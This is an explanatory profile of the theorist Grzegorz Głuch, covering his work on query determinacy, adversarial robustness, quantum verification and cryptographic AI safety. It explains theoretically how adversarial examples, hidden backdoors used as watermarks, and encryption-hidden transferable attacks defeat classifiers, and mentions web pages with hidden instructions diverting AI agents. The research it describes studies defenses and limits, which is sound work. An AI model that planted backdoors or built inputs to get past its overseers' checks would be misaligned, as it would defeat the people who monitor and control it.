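# Grzegorz Głuch: from a doctorate at EPFL to the theory of AI safety

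## Who is Grzegorz Głuch, and where has he studied and worked?

Grzegorz Głuch is a theoretical computer scientist, trained in Poland and Switzerland, who works on AI safety, cryptography and quantum complexity theory (the study of which problems quantum computers can solve efficiently). He also publishes as Greg Gluch. In his work on AI safety, he starts from a mathematical definition of what it would mean for a system to be safe in some respect, then tries to prove either that a method meeting the definition exists or that none can. Much other work in the field consists of testing models and fixing the faults found. He takes most of his tools for this approach from cryptography. In December 2025, *Quanta Magazine* featured one of his papers, on the limits of filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs.

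Głuch lists fifteen papers on his website, each with its authors in alphabetical order, as is customary in theoretical computer science. His place in a list of authors therefore doesn't show how much of the work he did.

### Wrocław, 2012 to 2018

Głuch studied for bachelor's degrees in mathematics and computer science at the same time, from 2012 to 2015, at the University of Wrocław. He stayed for a master's in computer science, which he finished in 2018. His work there with Jerzy Marcinkowski led to his first two publications, both about query determinacy, a problem in database theory.

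Suppose someone can see a database only through views, which are the answers to certain fixed queries. The views determine another query if they always contain enough information to compute its answer. For example, a view of a family-tree database might list everyone with their grandparents. That is enough to work out great-great-grandparents, who are the grandparents of grandparents, but not great-grandparents, because two databases can agree on every grandparent and still differ on great-grandparents. Determinacy is useful to engineers who want to answer a query from stored results, but it is a risk for anyone releasing part of a confidential database, because the released part may determine sensitive queries.

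In *Can One Escape Red Chains?*, Głuch, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2018) proved that no algorithm can decide determinacy in every case for regular path queries, which search a graph for pairs of points joined by a path whose labels fit a given pattern. The question had been open for about fifteen years. Their sequel, *The First Order Truth behind Undecidability of Regular Path Queries Determinacy* (2018), proved that the problem stays undecidable even when each query allows only a finite list of paths. They presented the first paper at LICS 2018, a conference on logic in computer science, and the second at ICDT 2019, a conference on database theory.

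Both proofs use a game. Refuting determinacy requires two databases that agree on all the views but disagree on the query. In the game, one database is green and the other red, and a player called Fugitive tries to build the pair. He begins with a green path that fits the query. Whenever a path of one colour fits a view, he must ensure that a path of the other colour fits the same view between the same two points. He loses if a red path that fits the query joins the ends of his starting path. Głuch and colleagues showed that Fugitive can win exactly when the views do not determine the query, and then designed views that force him to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An algorithm for determinacy would therefore predict whether an arbitrary machine accepts, which is impossible. In the first paper, Fugitive could choose a starting path as long as the computation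 required. Finite lists rule that out, and for the sequel Głuch and colleagues kept the plan but replaced nearly all of the construction. They also added an opponent, Crocodile, who picks which demand Fugitive must meet next.

### Lausanne, 2018 to 2024

In 2018 Głuch moved to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he received his doctorate in 2024. His advisers were Michael Kapralov and Rüdiger Urbanke. Kapralov works on sublinear algorithms, which answer questions about a large data set without reading all of it. Urbanke is an information theorist known for his work on error-correcting codes, and he also studies the theoretical foundations of machine learning. He won the Claude E. Shannon Award, a leading prize in information theory, in 2023. EPFL's *Michael Kapralov* and *Rüdiger Urbanke* pages list Kapralov as the main director of Głuch's doctorate and Urbanke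 as codirector. Głuch calls them a duo and names Urbanke first.

His thesis, *Quantum Protocols for ML, Physics, and Finance* (2024), presents protocols that do better with quantum mechanics than without it. The machine-learning part concerns attacks on trained models and bears most directly on his later work. Głuch also taught a graduate course at EPFL on quantum interactive proofs. The subject was close to other research at EPFL, which lists several cryptographers in its theory group. One of them, Thomas Vidick, also works on quantum complexity.

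### Berkeley, MIT and RESI

After his doctorate, Głuch became a postdoctoral researcher at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The exact starting date is unclear, but he held the post by October 2025, when he spoke to the ML and cryptography reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the group's announcement, he was a long-term visitor at MIT, and according to his website, he was still there in March 2026 while holding the Berkeley post.

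His host at the Simons Institute is Shafi Goldwasser, a former director of the institute and one of the founders of modern cryptography. She won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. She has coauthored most of his recent work on AI safety.

Głuch also belongs to the Simons Institute's Research Pod on Resilience in Brain, Natural, and Algorithmic Systems. The pod co-hosted the first event of the Berkeley Neuro-AI Resilience Center, a talk by the MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson. Goldwasser directs the center with Daniela Kaufer. According to the event notice (Jackson, in *Resilience in Action*), the center treats resilience as an idea shared by neuroscience and computing.

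*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026), a paper about attacks on AI models, gives Głuch's latest affiliation. The version online in October 2026 lists it as "UC Berkeley, RESI". RESI is the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which its founders announced in August 2026. Goldwasser founded it with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. Głuch already knew Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, who are among the organisers of the reading group where he had spoken the year before. The paper gives no job title, and his role at RESI does not appear to be public.

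RESI wants to lay the foundations for making superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "safe by design". On its donation page, RESI explains that this means specifying safety properties in advance and achieving them with mechanisms whose guarantees researchers can analyse before deployment. Its model is the history of encryption. For a long time people designed ciphers by trial and error, and others broke them. Then researchers defined security and built schemes that provably met the definition under stated assumptions. It is an open question whether the same approach will work for AI safety, and RESI calls the institute a bet. When it described its plans, it had not yet chosen the topics and leaders of its working groups.

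### The basic concepts

Głuch's papers on AI share a small vocabulary, most of which a toy case can illustrate. Imagine a machine that must learn which parcels a courier counts as heavy. The parcels weigh between 0 and 10 kilograms, spread evenly over the range, and the courier counts everything from 6 kilograms upward as heavy, but the machine does not know this limit. The distribution of weights, together with the rule that says which answers are correct, is a **learning task**. Gluch and colleagues write the rule as a function h, which equals 0 when y is a valid answer to the input x and 1 when it is not. A model f then has the error

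err(f) = Pr[h(x, f(x)) = 1],

the probability that it answers wrongly on an input x drawn at random from the distribution. In their formal definition the distribution and the rule are themselves drawn at random before anything else happens. Otherwise a model could have the number 6 built in from the start, and there would be nothing to learn.

**PAC learning**, short for "probably approximately correct", is the standard account of what it means to learn such a task, and goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. The learner sees random examples with their correct labels and must, with high probability, produce a model with low error. Suppose the parcel machine sets its own limit at the weight of the lightest parcel it has seen labelled heavy. This limit can never be too low. It is more than half a kilogram too high only if no example weighed between 6 and 6.5 kilograms. One random parcel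 misses that range with probability 0.95, and ninety in a row miss it with probability 0.95⁹⁰, just under one percent. So after ninety examples, the machine's error is at most 5 percent with probability above 99 percent. Głuch and his coauthors add a limit on computing power. They model learners as circuits, networks of elementary logical operations, and ask how large a circuit must be to learn a given task.

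Suppose the machine has learned a cutoff of 6.3 kilograms and misclassifies only about three ordinary parcels in a hundred. A customer can still avoid the charge for heavy parcels by packing every one to weigh 6.2 kilograms, which the machine will classify as light. Each of these parcels is an **adversarial example**, an input chosen to make a trained model err even though the model does well on ordinary inputs. PAC learning doesn't protect against them, because its guarantee covers only inputs that arrive at random. For an image classifier, an adversarial example may be a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice. For an AI agent that reads web pages, it may be a page with a hidden instruction that diverts the agent from its task.

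A proof about attackers in general has to specify what they may do and when. An **interactive protocol** is an exchange of messages between two parties with limited computing power, with rules for who wins. In the parcel case, the defender might publish the learned limit, the customer reply with a hundred parcels, and the defender then sort them and flag any suspicious ones. The customer wins if the machine gets most of them wrong and the flags do not reveal the attack. The order of the moves matters because a customer who has seen the figure of 6.3 can aim just below it, but has to guess if the parcels must be sent first. Goldwasser helped to introduce protocols of this kind to cryptography in the 1980s. They require a defence to hold against every opponent within the agreed limit on computing power, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

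This particular customer would probably lose. An ordinary batch of a hundred parcels has about three between 6 and 6.3 kilograms, and this batch has a hundred, so the defender only needs to count. A cleverer attacker would want inputs that pass for ordinary ones under any test the defender can afford. Two sources of data are **computationally indistinguishable** if no algorithm within a given budget can tell them apart much better than by guessing. Put as a formula, for every test R within the budget, the difference

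|Pr[R(x) = 1 for x from the first source] − Pr[R(x) = 1 for x from the second]|

must be very small. Encryption is the classic example. A good scheme turns the message "yes" into any of a huge number of meaningless-looking strings, and "no" into any of a huge number of others. The two sets have no string in common, or the recipient could not decrypt reliably. Yet someone without the key, looking at a single string, can do hardly better than toss a coin. The budget is an essential part of the definition, since with unlimited time one could try every key.

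Nobody has proved outright that encryption of this kind is secure. Cryptographers rely on a **cryptographic assumption**, an unproved but widely held belief that a certain problem cannot be solved efficiently. One such problem, which Głuch has used in his quantum work, is called Learning With Errors. Equations such as a + b = 5 and a − b = 1 are easy to solve. Learning With Errors involves thousands of equations in hundreds of unknowns, calculated with remainders after division by a fixed number, and the right-hand side of every equation is shifted by a small random amount. The usual method of adding and subtracting equations makes these errors accumulate until they hide the solution, and cryptographers assume that no other method is fast either, even on a quantum computer. A proof of this would also settle an open question by showing that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve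 even though their solutions are easy to check. Many of Głuch's theorems are therefore conditional: if certain problems are hard, then a certain kind of attack always succeeds, or a certain kind of defence cannot exist. If someone found a fast algorithm for one of those problems, the theorems that assume it is hard would still be true, but they would no longer show which attacks or defences are possible.

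## What did he work on during his doctorate?

Most of Głuch's papers from his years at EPFL are about machine learning. Four of them, which appeared at conferences between 2020 and 2023, deal with adversarial examples. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists Urbanke as a coauthor of all four and Khashayar Barooti, then also at EPFL, as a third author of the 2023 paper. Głuch and Urbanke started from the usual assumption that an attacker can alter an input only slightly. By 2023 they let the attacker submit any input, but required proof that it came from the ordinary source.

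### Small perturbations

A classifier treats a photograph as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the file. The L2 distance between two photographs is the straight-line distance between their points. In 2019 one of the best defences against small L2 changes was randomized smoothing, which makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them with the original model, and returns the most common answer. A slight change to the photograph barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it seldom changes the result.

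Smoothing can also ruin an accurate classifier. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) gives an example where all inputs lie in two separate discs, one for each class. The classifier labels points in the left disc "minus" and all other points "plus", so it makes no mistakes. But with enough noise, most noisy copies of a point in the left disc land outside it. The smoothed classifier then labels every input "plus" and is wrong half the time.

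They wanted a method that would turn any accurate classifier into one that is accurate and provably robust, using only the original's answers. Their solution replaces the noise with a random partition. If the two classes are at least a distance r apart, cutting the space into cells narrower than r, for example with a randomly shifted grid, ensures that no cell contains inputs from both classes. The new classifier gives every input in a cell the same answer, which is the old classifier's majority answer on real inputs from that cell. It gets a cell wrong only if the old classifier erred on at least half the inputs there, so the error at most doubles. An attacker can change an answer only by pushing an input across a cell wall, and few inputs are close to a wall because the walls are placed at random.

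Let f be the old classifier and g the new one. For an attacker who can move inputs by at most ε in d dimensions, they proved that on average over the random partitions

err_ε(g) ≤ 2·S(dε/α) + 2·err(f) + O(α).

The left side is the share of inputs on which the attacker can make g err. S(r) is the share of inputs one would have to remove to leave a gap of r between the classes. The user chooses α, which sets the trade-off between extra error and the size of attack covered. O(α) means at most a fixed multiple of α.

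The method's weakness is that its guarantee shrinks as the number of dimensions, d, grows. Suppose the classes are 1 apart and α is 0.01. Then, ignoring constants, the guarantee covers changes up to 0.01/d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 dimensions, so the permitted change is less than a ten-millionth of the distance between the classes. The bound improves if the inputs lie on a surface of much lower dimension. The method also needs unlabelled inputs to work out the majority in each cell, unless one assumes without proof that points spread evenly over the cell would give the same majority. Głuch and Urbanke checked the bounds on two artificial distributions and left a practical running time as an open problem.

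This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows where all the walls are. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had given a reason to consider weaker attackers. They showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some tasks are easy to learn accurately but no efficient algorithm can learn them robustly. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) therefore limited what the attacker could find out. Researchers usually distinguish white-box attackers, who see the whole model, from black-box attackers, who see only its answers. Głuch and Urbanke treated these as two ends of a scale and measured the distance between them in queries. The query complexity of attacking a learning algorithm is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can, with probability 0.99, do at least half as much damage as the best white-box attacker. The query-limited attacker has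 unlimited computing power and knows the task and the algorithm, but not the training examples.

Their main lower bound comes from a counting argument. The attacker has to end up with a plan, a rule that states where to move each input. Each query gives a yes or a no, so q queries can lead to at most 2^q different plans. Suppose that any single plan works against at most a share p of the classifiers that training might have produced. The attacker then succeeds with probability at most 2^q·p, which gives

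q ≥ log₂(0.99/p).

If no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Unpredictability in the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, makes p small. When training could have put the boundary in many quite different places, no single plan works for many of them. Głuch and Urbanke say such boundaries have high entropy.

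The number of queries an attacker needs can vary greatly between algorithms on the same task. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example, so its boundary in one region reveals little about its boundary elsewhere. Głuch and Urbanke proved that, on an artificial task with two parallel line segments, the number of queries needed against this classifier grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the classifier is a straight line, they expect an attacker to find it with two binary searches, however large the training set was.

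They also studied a simple type of neural network on a task with two concentric spheres. Earlier experiments in 500 dimensions had produced a network with an estimated error of 10⁻²⁰ that an attacker could still fool on half of all inputs. For a simplified model of such a network's errors, they proved that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the dimension. For more realistic models, they had to rely on a conjecture.

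These bounds are too low to protect a deployed system, since an attacker can send a few thousand queries with a script. Głuch and Urbanke wrote that a general defence would arguably solve the problem if it forced attackers to use a number of queries exponential in the dimension. Their best general defence, the random partition from 2019, had a far smaller bound.

### Learning from counterexamples

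A limit on distance is a poor measure of whether two images look the same to a person. Rotating a photograph moves it a long way in L2 distance but hardly changes how it looks. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh had also shown that a defence against one kind of change may not help against another. Głuch and Urbanke dropped the limit on distance in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness*, a spotlight paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Most of the paper is about a question in learning theory, which is how much faster one can learn from mistakes than from random examples.

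The answer depends on the VC dimension, which measures how rich a class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The parcel machine's cutoffs have VC dimension 1 because a cutoff can label any single parcel heavy or light, but no cutoff labels the lighter of two parcels heavy and the heavier one light. In PAC learning, a class of VC dimension d may require about d/ε examples to reach error ε. One reason is that it takes about 1/ε random examples to find one that a model with error ε gets wrong.

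Głuch and Urbanke compared this with a version of equivalence-query learning, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. The learner proposes a model, and a teacher replies with a counterexample, an input that the model gets wrong. In their version, the teacher draws the counterexample at random from the natural distribution, restricted to the model's mistakes.

The error would halve in every round if the learner could use a helper on exactly the inputs the current model gets wrong. By the PAC bound, a number of counterexamples proportional to d is enough to train a helper that is right on at least half of those inputs, so about log₂(1/ε) rounds would bring the error down to ε. But the learner does not know which inputs those are, and if it did, it could just reverse the model's answers on them.

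Głuch and Urbanke solved this by letting all the helpers vote. In each round the learner asks for counterexamples to the current vote. It also asks for counterexamples to altered versions of the vote, in which it has reversed the answers at a given level of confidence. This brings in inputs that the vote already classifies correctly, so that the next helper doesn't undo earlier progress. A cap on the vote total stops any region from becoming so confidently wrong that later helpers can't correct it. With a fixed probability of success, the method needs

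O(d · log⁹(1/ε))

counterexamples. As ε shrinks, this grows exponentially more slowly than d/ε.

Ignoring constants, the advantage appears only when the model makes fewer than about one mistake in two quadrillion inputs, because only then is log₂⁹(1/ε) smaller than 1/ε. Głuch and Urbanke think the ninth power is an artefact of their proof and that the true figure is d·log(1/ε), which would help at ordinary error levels too.

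An adversarial example makes the current model err, so it can serve as a counterexample, and an attacker can act as the teacher. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele had found in 2019 that training on adversarial examples that still resemble real data often makes models more accurate on ordinary inputs. Głuch and Urbanke reproduced some of these experiments on a set of small pictures of clothing and saw their own theorem as an explanation of the results. The theorem fits the experiments only approximately, because an attack doesn't sample a model's mistakes in their natural proportions and neural networks don't learn by this kind of vote.

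They also turned the theorem into a possible defence. If a learner shows an attacker one model after another, and the attacker always returns a mistake drawn in the natural proportions, the learner soon has an accurate model. But the attacker could play both roles alone, and so learn the task from just as few examples. If the task is too hard for the attacker to learn that way, the attacker must fail to return such a mistake for at least one of the models. The argument follows proofs in cryptography that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard.

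The result is weak as a defence. An attacker who finds one fooling input and submits it repeatedly does not meet the condition but still does harm. The argument also does not show which of the models resisted. In an earlier version, *Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Głuch and Urbanke described the goal as a defence that adapts to its attacker and ends with a provably robust model, which they achieved only in a simplified setting. The NeurIPS version states that the result gives no provable defence for real systems.

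### Requiring proof from the attacker

Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser had removed the limit on distance in another way in 2020. They let the attacker submit any inputs, but allowed the classifier to see them before choosing a model and to refuse to answer some of them. They also proved that the classifier may need a number of test inputs proportional to the VC dimension to guarantee anything useful about errors and refusals together.

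Barooti, Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness in the Quantum Model*, asked whether the attacker could instead convince the classifier that the inputs came from the true source. If so, the classifier would make mistakes no more often under attack than on ordinary inputs, and researchers would not need to define what counts as a small change.

This looks hopeless with ordinary data. Counting was enough to catch the customer who sent a hundred parcels of 6.2 kilograms, but suppose the source produces random strings of n bits, all equally likely. If an attacker sends only strings that the classifier gets wrong, none of them looks unusual. The classifier can't gather useful statistics either, because it receives only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ possible strings. It would need evidence that the attacker chose the strings at random, and quantum mechanics can supply such evidence.

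In their model, the source emits quantum states in place of ordinary inputs. Each state is a superposition of all possible inputs, written

|ψ⟩ = Σₓ √D(x) |x⟩,

where D(x) is the probability of the input x. Measuring the state yields x with exactly that probability. Barooti and colleagues call the untrusted sender the prover and the classifier's side the verifier, as in the theory of interactive proofs. The verifier has a circuit, obtained during training, that produces nearly the same state.

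In the simplest version, the verifier also has a quantum computer. In each round the prover sends a state, and only then does the verifier toss a coin. On heads, the verifier measures the state and keeps the result as an input to classify. On tails, it compares the state with its own copy in a swap test, which succeeds with probability

½(1 + s²),

where s is the overlap between the states, from 0 for states with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. If the prover sends a hand-picked string instead of the superposition over all strings, s is 2^(−n/2) and the test succeeds only about half the time. Cheating in the rounds that matter and behaving in the others is not an option, because the prover has to send the state before the coin toss.

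A verifier that has only an ordinary computer and can exchange only ordinary messages can't examine the prover's quantum states itself, so it needs cryptography. In 2018, Urmila Mahadev showed how an ordinary computer can check the work of an untrusted quantum one. Her protocol makes the prover commit to a state before learning which measurement to perform, and cheating would require breaking encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The protocol applied to yes-or-no problems, and Barooti and colleagues extended it to drawing samples from a distribution. They thank Thomas Vidick for discussions and lecture notes that helped them with these techniques.

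Głuch's earlier papers limited distance, queries or the choice of counterexamples. This one limits only the attacker's computing power, and the defence has to meet the two standard requirements for an interactive proof: the verifier accepts an honest prover, and a cheating prover can't get bad inputs accepted.

In the final version, *Breaking a Classical Barrier for Classifying Arbitrary Test Examples in the Quantum Model*, Barooti, Głuch and Urbanke (2023) showed that their protocol can beat the limit of Goldwasser and her three coauthors. On a task that those four had built to prove their limit, an ordinary classifier needs a number of test inputs proportional to the VC dimension d, while the quantum protocol needs a number of states that grows only as a power of log d. The comparison counts one quantum state as one ordinary input. It also ignores the resources needed for training, in which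 the verifier has to obtain both the circuit and a classifier that stays accurate when the distribution shifts slightly.

The approach has other restrictions. Even an honest prover uses up most of its states on tests. For the ordinary verifier, the proof covers only provers that behave the same way in every round. The largest obstacle is that cameras and web pages don't produce superpositions, which Barooti and colleagues thought the approach probably needed.

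Even where it works, the protocol shows only that an input is typical of the source. Barooti and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching a right-hand bend. An attacker who controls the camera could replace the image with a genuine picture of a left-hand bend. The classifier would label the picture correctly, but the car would turn the wrong way.

Głuch's later AI safety papers, on watermarks and on detecting or correcting adversarial inputs, also define security through interactive protocols, but without quantum states.

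### Generalization, clustering and entanglement

Głuch and Urbanke also studied why neural networks do well on inputs outside their training data. In *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting* (2023), they define a function's complexity as the negative logarithm of the chance that a network with random weights comes close to it, so functions that many settings of the weights can produce count as simple. Their bound on the extra error on new data grows with the square root of the complexity divided by the number of examples. For a small network with one input, the complexity of a function made of straight pieces depends on how many times its slope changes. For a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as a polynomial, the complexity is essentially the same for every function, so simple functions need as much data as complicated ones. The bound assumes a learner that picks its weights at random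 according to how well they fit the data, which noisy gradient descent only approximates.

Their other paper on the theory of neural networks, *Noether* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021), applies Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities such as energy. They showed that a network's symmetries restrict the path its weights take during training. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, doubling u and halving v doesn't change the output. As a result, u² − v² stays constant when training proceeds in very small steps. Later papers discuss their framework, including the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026).

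With Kapralov, his other adviser, Głuch worked on finding clusters in very large networks, or graphs. *Spectral Clustering Oracles in Sublinear Time* (2021) deals with graphs made up of k groups of points, with many links within groups and few between them. Its algorithm can tell which group a point belongs to without reading the whole graph. It uses short random walks from different points to estimate how close the points are in a geometric picture of the graph. For n points, both the preparation and each query can take roughly √n steps if the groups are clear enough, although the preparation time grows exponentially with a power of k. Głuch and his coauthors believed it was the first spectral clustering algorithm to run in less time than it takes to read the graph.

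The last of his main EPFL papers is about entanglement, the quantum link between separated particles. Two players who share entangled particles can win some games more often than any players who share only random numbers. For some entangled states, though, shared random numbers can imitate every result in a standard game. In *Nonlocality under Computational Assumptions*, Barooti, Gheorghiu, Głuch and Renou (2023) noticed that this imitation seems to need a great deal of computation. They proved that if Learning With Errors is hard for quantum computers, then for every entangled state of two parties there is a game that efficient players can win reliably with that state but not without entanglement. The referee needs only an ordinary computer and three rounds of questions. Proving this without any assumption would settle an open question about the limits of quantum computers. The paper appeared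 at STOC 2024, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its method belongs to quantum interactive proofs, the subject of the course Głuch taught at EPFL.

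## How did he come to AI safety?

The phrase "AI safety" first appears in the title of one of Głuch's papers in 2024, his last year at EPFL. His earlier papers in ML Anthology's list had titles about robust classifiers, adversarial attacks and arbitrary test examples. *Unified Taxonomy in AI Safety* (Głuch, Nagarajan and Turan, 2024), presented at an ICML workshop, proves that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark that exposes stolen models, a defense against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every model. Sebastian Pokutta joined them that October for a longer version, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Turan and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. It also proves that any attack that fools every model would supply a building block for encryption.

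Głuch's earliest listed paper with Goldwasser dates from April 2025. He still gave EPFL as his affiliation on both 2024 versions, so he had adopted the new label before that paper appeared.

Głuch's move to AI safety changed the name of his research more than its subject. The abstract of *Unified Taxonomy in AI Safety* gives watermarks and defenses against adversarial attacks as its examples of safety. Głuch had studied such defenses since 2019, and his 2023 quantum paper already treated one as an interactive protocol. Watermarks were a new topic for him, and he now worked with ordinary data and used encryption to construct attacks. He later worked with Goldwasser on harmful text from language models. By October 2025 he was presenting his research as AI safety. According to Głuch, he gave a talk called "What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI Safety?" at both MIT and New York University that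 month, and spoke at an alignment conference of the UK's AI Security Institute.

None of the four seems to have described how the group formed, but Sai Ganesh Nagarajan is the likely link. He joined EPFL's theory group as a postdoc in 2021 and moved to Pokutta's group at the Zuse Institute Berlin in November 2023. Berkant Turan, who was a doctoral student there, works on prover-verifier games, in which one model has to give another evidence that it can check. Pokutta's group therefore already used interactive proofs, the subject Głuch had taught in Lausanne. MATH+'s *Expanding Merlin-Arthur Classifiers Interpretable Neural Networks through Interactive Proof Systems* describes a Berlin project that uses them to explain classifiers' decisions. It names Pokutta as one of the project's heads and Turan as a member, and lists the joint paper among the project's publications. Głuch's papers usually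 list authors alphabetically, but the longer version puts him first, where machine learning papers normally put the main contributor. A note credits Turan and Nagarajan with equal contributions.

### Three games between Alice and Bob

The paper opens with two employees of a company that wants to publish a model. Alice has to mark the model so that the company can recognise a copy only by sending it queries. She plans to hide a backdoor that makes the model answer certain natural-looking inputs wrongly. Bob has to make the same model robust, so that no such inputs remain. Alice can't succeed if Bob always can, and the theorem grew out of asking whether one of them must succeed.

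Głuch and colleagues turn this into three games, each with its own rules for who sends what. All three use an error level ε and limits on both players' computing power. If ε is 0.02, for example, a good model errs on at most 2 percent of natural inputs.

In the watermark game, Alice trains a good model and sends it to Bob, the suspected thief, along with a batch of inputs. Bob sends back answers. Alice has a **backdoor-based watermark** if a Bob with little computing power always gets more than 2ε (here 4 percent) of the batch wrong and can't tell the batch from natural inputs. An innocent competitor who has as much computing power as Alice and trains a model from scratch must be able to answer with at most 4 percent errors. The thief must therefore have less computing power than Alice, because otherwise he could train his own model and answer as an innocent competitor would.

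The definition leaves open who counts the errors, because Alice doesn't know all the right answers. She would struggle to tell a thief with 5 percent errors from a competitor with 4 percent. Głuch and colleagues therefore allow for a referee who knows the answers. If the watermark causes far more errors than the minimum, Alice doesn't need the referee. She can train a second model from scratch and check whether Bob's answers differ from that model's on many inputs.

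In the defense game, Bob trains a good model and shows it to Alice. She replies with a batch of inputs, and Bob decides whether to flag it. He has an **adversarial defense** if he lets natural batches through and if, for every Alice within her budget, either he flags her batch or his model errs on at most 7ε of it. At ε = 0.02, the limit is 14 percent.

In a **transferable attack**, Alice sends Bob a batch of inputs without supplying or seeing his model. The attack works if every Bob within his budget, which is at least as large as hers, gets more than 4 percent of the batch wrong and can't distinguish it from natural inputs. Researchers already knew of attacks that carry over from one model to another, including attacks on language models. This definition is stricter because the same attack has to fool every possible defender within the budget.

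### Why one of the three must exist

The proof uses a game in which Alice tries to plant a watermark and Bob tries to remove it. Each player chooses any program below a certain size. Alice's program produces a model and a batch of inputs. A coin toss then decides whether Bob's program receives her batch or a natural one. If the batch is hers, Bob wins by flagging it or by answering with at most 2ε errors. If it is natural, he wins only by answering that well without flagging it. He also wins if Alice's model is inaccurate.

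The number of programs is finite, so by a theorem of John von Neumann, each player has a best way of choosing among them at random. The value of the game is the probability that Bob wins when both players choose this way. The proof has two main cases, depending on whether this value is at least 19/24.

If it does, Bob can build a defense. He trains an ordinary model f and shows Alice only f. When her batch arrives, he uses his best strategy to produce a second set of answers. He flags the batch if the strategy flags it, or if the second set differs from f's answers on more than 3ε of the inputs (6 percent in the example). If he doesn't flag the batch and the second set has at most 4 percent errors, then f has at most 10 percent errors, which is within the limit of 14 percent.

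If the value is lower, Alice has a strategy that works against every program Bob could have chosen. Her batch looks natural to all of them, and none can answer it reliably. If a competitor with a budget as large as hers could answer it with a model trained from scratch, she has a watermark. Otherwise, Bob's difficulty doesn't depend on her model, and she can send the batch without the model as a transferable attack.

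The same argument shows how much computing power Bob needs. His best strategy might draw on far too many programs to store, but Richard Lipton and Neal Young proved in 1994 that choosing at random from a short list does almost as well. For programs of size T, the list needs roughly T entries, up to logarithmic factors, so a program containing the whole list has size about T². If a task allows neither a watermark nor a transferable attack, Bob can defend against any attacker limited to T operations by using about T². Against an attacker with a million operations, he needs on the order of a trillion.

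The workshop version had a much larger gap. Ignoring constants, a defender with 2¹⁰⁰ operations was safe only from attackers with up to 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. With the later bound, the same defender is safe from attackers with up to about eleven trillion.

The theorem's scope is much more impressive than its probabilities. The defense it guarantees lets a natural batch through with probability at least 13/24 and a harmful one with probability at most 11/24. Bob could get 12/24 on both by ignoring the batch and tossing a fair coin. The theorem also treats each input size separately. One of the three schemes must exist for at least a third of all sizes, but a different one may be needed for the others.

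The proof also does not show which scheme a given task has, since nobody can search through all programs of a given size. Głuch and colleagues suggest approximating the game by training neural networks against each other with existing algorithms for large games, but they report no experiments.

### Tasks that allow a defense

Głuch and colleagues proved a stronger result for tasks whose rule comes from a class of bounded VC dimension. These tasks always have a defense, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. This defense rarely fails, unlike the one in the general theorem. They adapted it from the 2020 method of Goldwasser and her three coauthors, which refuses to answer suspicious inputs.

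The method searches for another classifier that fits the training examples as well as f does but disagrees with f on many inputs in the batch. If a customer sends a hundred parcels of 6.2 kilograms to the parcel machine, whose cutoff is 6.3, a cutoff of 6.1 fits the machine's training examples equally well but labels all hundred parcels heavy. The training examples evidently don't determine how to classify these parcels. Bob flags the batch if the fraction of inputs on which the classifiers disagree exceeds two thirds of ε, or about 1.3 percent. With enough training examples, a class of low VC dimension can't produce many such disagreements on natural inputs.

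For VC dimension d, the proof uses d·log²(d)/ε³ training examples and a batch of the same size, which comes to millions of inputs at ε = 0.02 and d = 10. It also assumes that Bob can quickly find a classifier that fits his examples, which isn't possible for every class. Large neural networks have such high VC dimension that the result has little bearing on them, and Głuch and colleagues think theory has to go beyond VC dimension to explain modern networks.

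Some tasks of bounded VC dimension allow a watermark too. In the paper's example, the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 100d², and an unknown rule marks exactly d of them. Alice trains her model to give wrong answers on some of the marked numbers she has seen, and later uses those numbers as queries. A thief can't recognise them because he has seen too few examples. At ε = 0.02, and again ignoring constants, Alice's budget is about five thousand times the thief's.

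### An attack hidden by encryption

A transferable attack seems hard to achieve because more difficult inputs should be easier to notice. To construct one, Głuch and colleagues used **fully homomorphic encryption**, which lets anyone run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it. Craig Gentry built the first such scheme in 2009.

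In their task, an unknown line through the centre of a circle divides the points on the circle into two classes. Half of the inputs are ordinary points and half are encrypted. The correct answer for an encrypted point is its class, also encrypted. A learner can estimate the line from the ordinary examples and then classify encrypted points without decrypting them.

Alice estimates the line, picks points very close to it, encrypts them, and mixes them with ordinary random points in the usual proportion. Bob's estimate is slightly off too, so his mistakes also fall near the line. In the parcel example, counting exposed the customer whose whole batch lay just below the cutoff, but Bob can't count the points near the line because the encryption hides where they are.

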